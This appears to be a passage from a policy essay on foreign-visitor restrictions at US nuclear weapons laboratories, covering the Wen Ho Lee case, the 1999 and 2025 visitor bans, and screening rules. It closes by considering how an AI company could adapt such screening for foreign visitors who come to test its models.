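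By then the press had a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. He was born in Taiwan and had been an American citizen since 1974. The laboratory fired him in March 1999. Investigators had suspected him of giving China the W-88's design. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences over copying weapons codes to an insecure network and portable tapes, but never with spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had held him.

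Lee's copying showed that Los Alamos supervised its own staff poorly. Lee was a citizen and an employee with a security clearance, so his copying was not evidence about foreign visitors.

The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, had attacked proposals for a moratorium on visitors, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (1999). But before the case collapsed, Congress barred citizens of every listed country from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories. The ban was part of the defence act for fiscal 2000, which also restricted military exchanges with China. The act required the secretary to certify that the visitor programmes met presidential security directives, and kept the ban in place for at least 45 days afterwards. The ban ran from November 1999 to 12 October 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume*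 (2000).

The secretary could waive the ban case by case, and Congress exempted some visits under international agreements. Russian officials watched the measurement of a warhead core at Los Alamos in August 2000, while the ban was in force, so they must have had a waiver or an exemption.

A less formal exchange between American and Chinese weapons scientists began in 1994. They discussed arms control and ways to protect nuclear material from theft, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in July 1998. The exchange ended after the Cox Report's accusations, even though both countries wanted to keep plutonium and uranium from being stolen.

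### Visitors, insiders and hackers

The public record contains few confirmed losses through visits, and the clearest ones were accidents. Laboratory employees accidentally revealed classified information to foreign visitors at unclassified workshops, and a newsletter containing classified information went to 11 foreign visitors. The auditors also heard about recent cases of possible theft in which foreigners at the laboratories had played a prominent part, but the details were secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much visitors have taken.

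Insiders have done the best-documented damage. Theodore Hall, an American, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, gave the Soviet Union bomb secrets from Los Alamos in the 1940s. Fuchs was both a foreign guest and an insider, because he had come with an official British team and had permission to see the secrets. Peter Lee, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had described classified fusion research to Chinese scientists in Beijing in 1985, where no laboratory escort could have stopped him.

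Hackers can steal data from a laboratory without visiting it. In 2011 they stole data from Oak Ridge, another national laboratory, which then cut its internet connection. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. The Energy Department said the attack had affected only a small number of its systems.

This record gives the laboratories better reason to supervise staff and repair software than to ban short visits. But it probably understates what visitors have learned, because investigators can trace a copied file or a break-in much more easily than what a visitor remembers from a conversation.

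### Small disclosures and the cost of stopping them

Security officials worry more about many harmless-looking conversations than about one stolen document. The counterintelligence specialists GAO consulted said that even a short visit can show a foreign intelligence service what to target, and that repeated contact creates relationships it can use later. In *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, Ison (2026) stated the Energy Department's current view that "unclassified does not always mean low risk". British and Norwegian officials similarly concluded from their warhead exercises that individually harmless answers could together reveal a secret.

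The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it can be true even if no single visit causes a visible loss. It could justify banning almost any contact between scientists. Counterintelligence staff can make it more precise by recording what each visitor asked and learned, then checking whether the answers together reveal something sensitive.

Scientists replied that restrictions would deprive the laboratories of recruits and partners. In 2000 two Asian American academic associations urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories. They were protesting mainly against the treatment of Lee, so their boycott is weak evidence about the harm from the visitor ban. Los Alamos and Sandia cancelled visits while waiting for background checks, which is more direct evidence.

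Strict rules can also shift contact with foreign visitors to places that are harder to monitor. When one laboratory limited after-hours access for visitors from sensitive countries, their host moved them and the research to a building elsewhere.

### The new ban and the visitors who still come

Congress's defence act for fiscal 2025 again barred citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the weapons laboratories, starting in April 2025. The current version of the ban, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, dates from December 2025. It also covers weapons factories and sites that support nuclear propulsion for warships, but not areas open to the public.

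The energy secretary can waive the ban for a named person by certifying to Congress, 30 days in advance, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified information. The department must also consult other agencies and check that the visitor has no undisclosed links to the four countries' military or intelligence organisations. Ison told a House committee in July 2026 that everyone covered by the ban at the three laboratories had lost access except three people with waivers.

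The law makes exceptions for green-card holders, IAEA inspections and some exchanges on nuclear proliferation and terrorism under binding agreements. The department may therefore admit a Chinese IAEA inspector to a building but, without a waiver, must turn away a Chinese scientist who has only an invitation. A voluntary visit has less legal protection than a treaty inspection when a government becomes suspicious.

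The department's other 14 laboratories remain open to Chinese visitors. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), Lee and Senator Tom Cotton cited about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 longer research assignments and 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The visits and assignments total about 3,200, and MeriTalk reported that 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval the year before. If both figures count the same things, the ban at the weapons laboratories did not reduce the total.

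Lee and Cotton want to close the other laboratories too. They introduced the GATE Act in March 2025, but Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). In August 2026, Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) described a House version that would bar nationals of the four countries and Cuba from all 17 laboratories unless they had a waiver. Ison warned that blanket bans could harm American science and said the department preferred to concentrate its controls where the risk was highest. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary of energy, told senators that the department's rules left officials and laboratory employees too much discretion, MeriTalk reported.

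The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) sets out the main rules. A request must state what the visitors will see, which areas they will enter and why. Visitors from countries the department considers risky also fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the government searches its files before they arrive. The department recommends allowing at least 45 days for this search, and Berkeley Lab warns its staff that approval can take 60 days. Congress has said background reviews should take no more than 15 days.

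The order defines nationality more broadly than the Commerce Department's export rules do, because it also takes account of where visitors were born and who employs them.

### Screening visitors to an AI company

An AI company could adapt several of the laboratories' rules for visits to its own offices, though it does not have to follow them.

The company would need the visitors' names in advance. It cannot search the FBI's files, so a thorough check would depend on the American government's help. A wait of 45 to 60 days would also be hard to fit into testing before release; METR, for example, had only ten business days with Mythos 5.1. The company and the government could solve this by clearing a group of possible visitors before a model was ready. The Energy Department's file searches remain valid for two years, so the same people could return for several tests without a new search.

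Visitors would also need a separate area, with their own computers and no route past engineers' desks. A whiteboard or an unlocked screen at an AI company can expose as much as the boxes in the hallway did. The Energy Department requires hosts to understand the work their visitors will do. At an AI company, a researcher would be a better host than a press officer, because the researcher could notice when a question about a safety test was really about how the company had trained the model.

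After the visit, the company should debrief the host and escorts, as the Energy Department's counterintelligence officers do. The company could record which questions came up, what the visitors learned and whether anyone strayed from the agreed subjects. Comparing notes from several visits would help it spot small disclosures that add up. The visitors' government will probably debrief them too, so the company should show them only what it is willing to let that government know.

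These records would also help if an unrelated spy case made the visits look suspicious. The weapons laboratories were in a weak position to defend their visitors in 1999 because they had checked so few of them. An AI company with complete records could at least show Congress who had come and what they had seen, though that might not be enough to keep the programme going.
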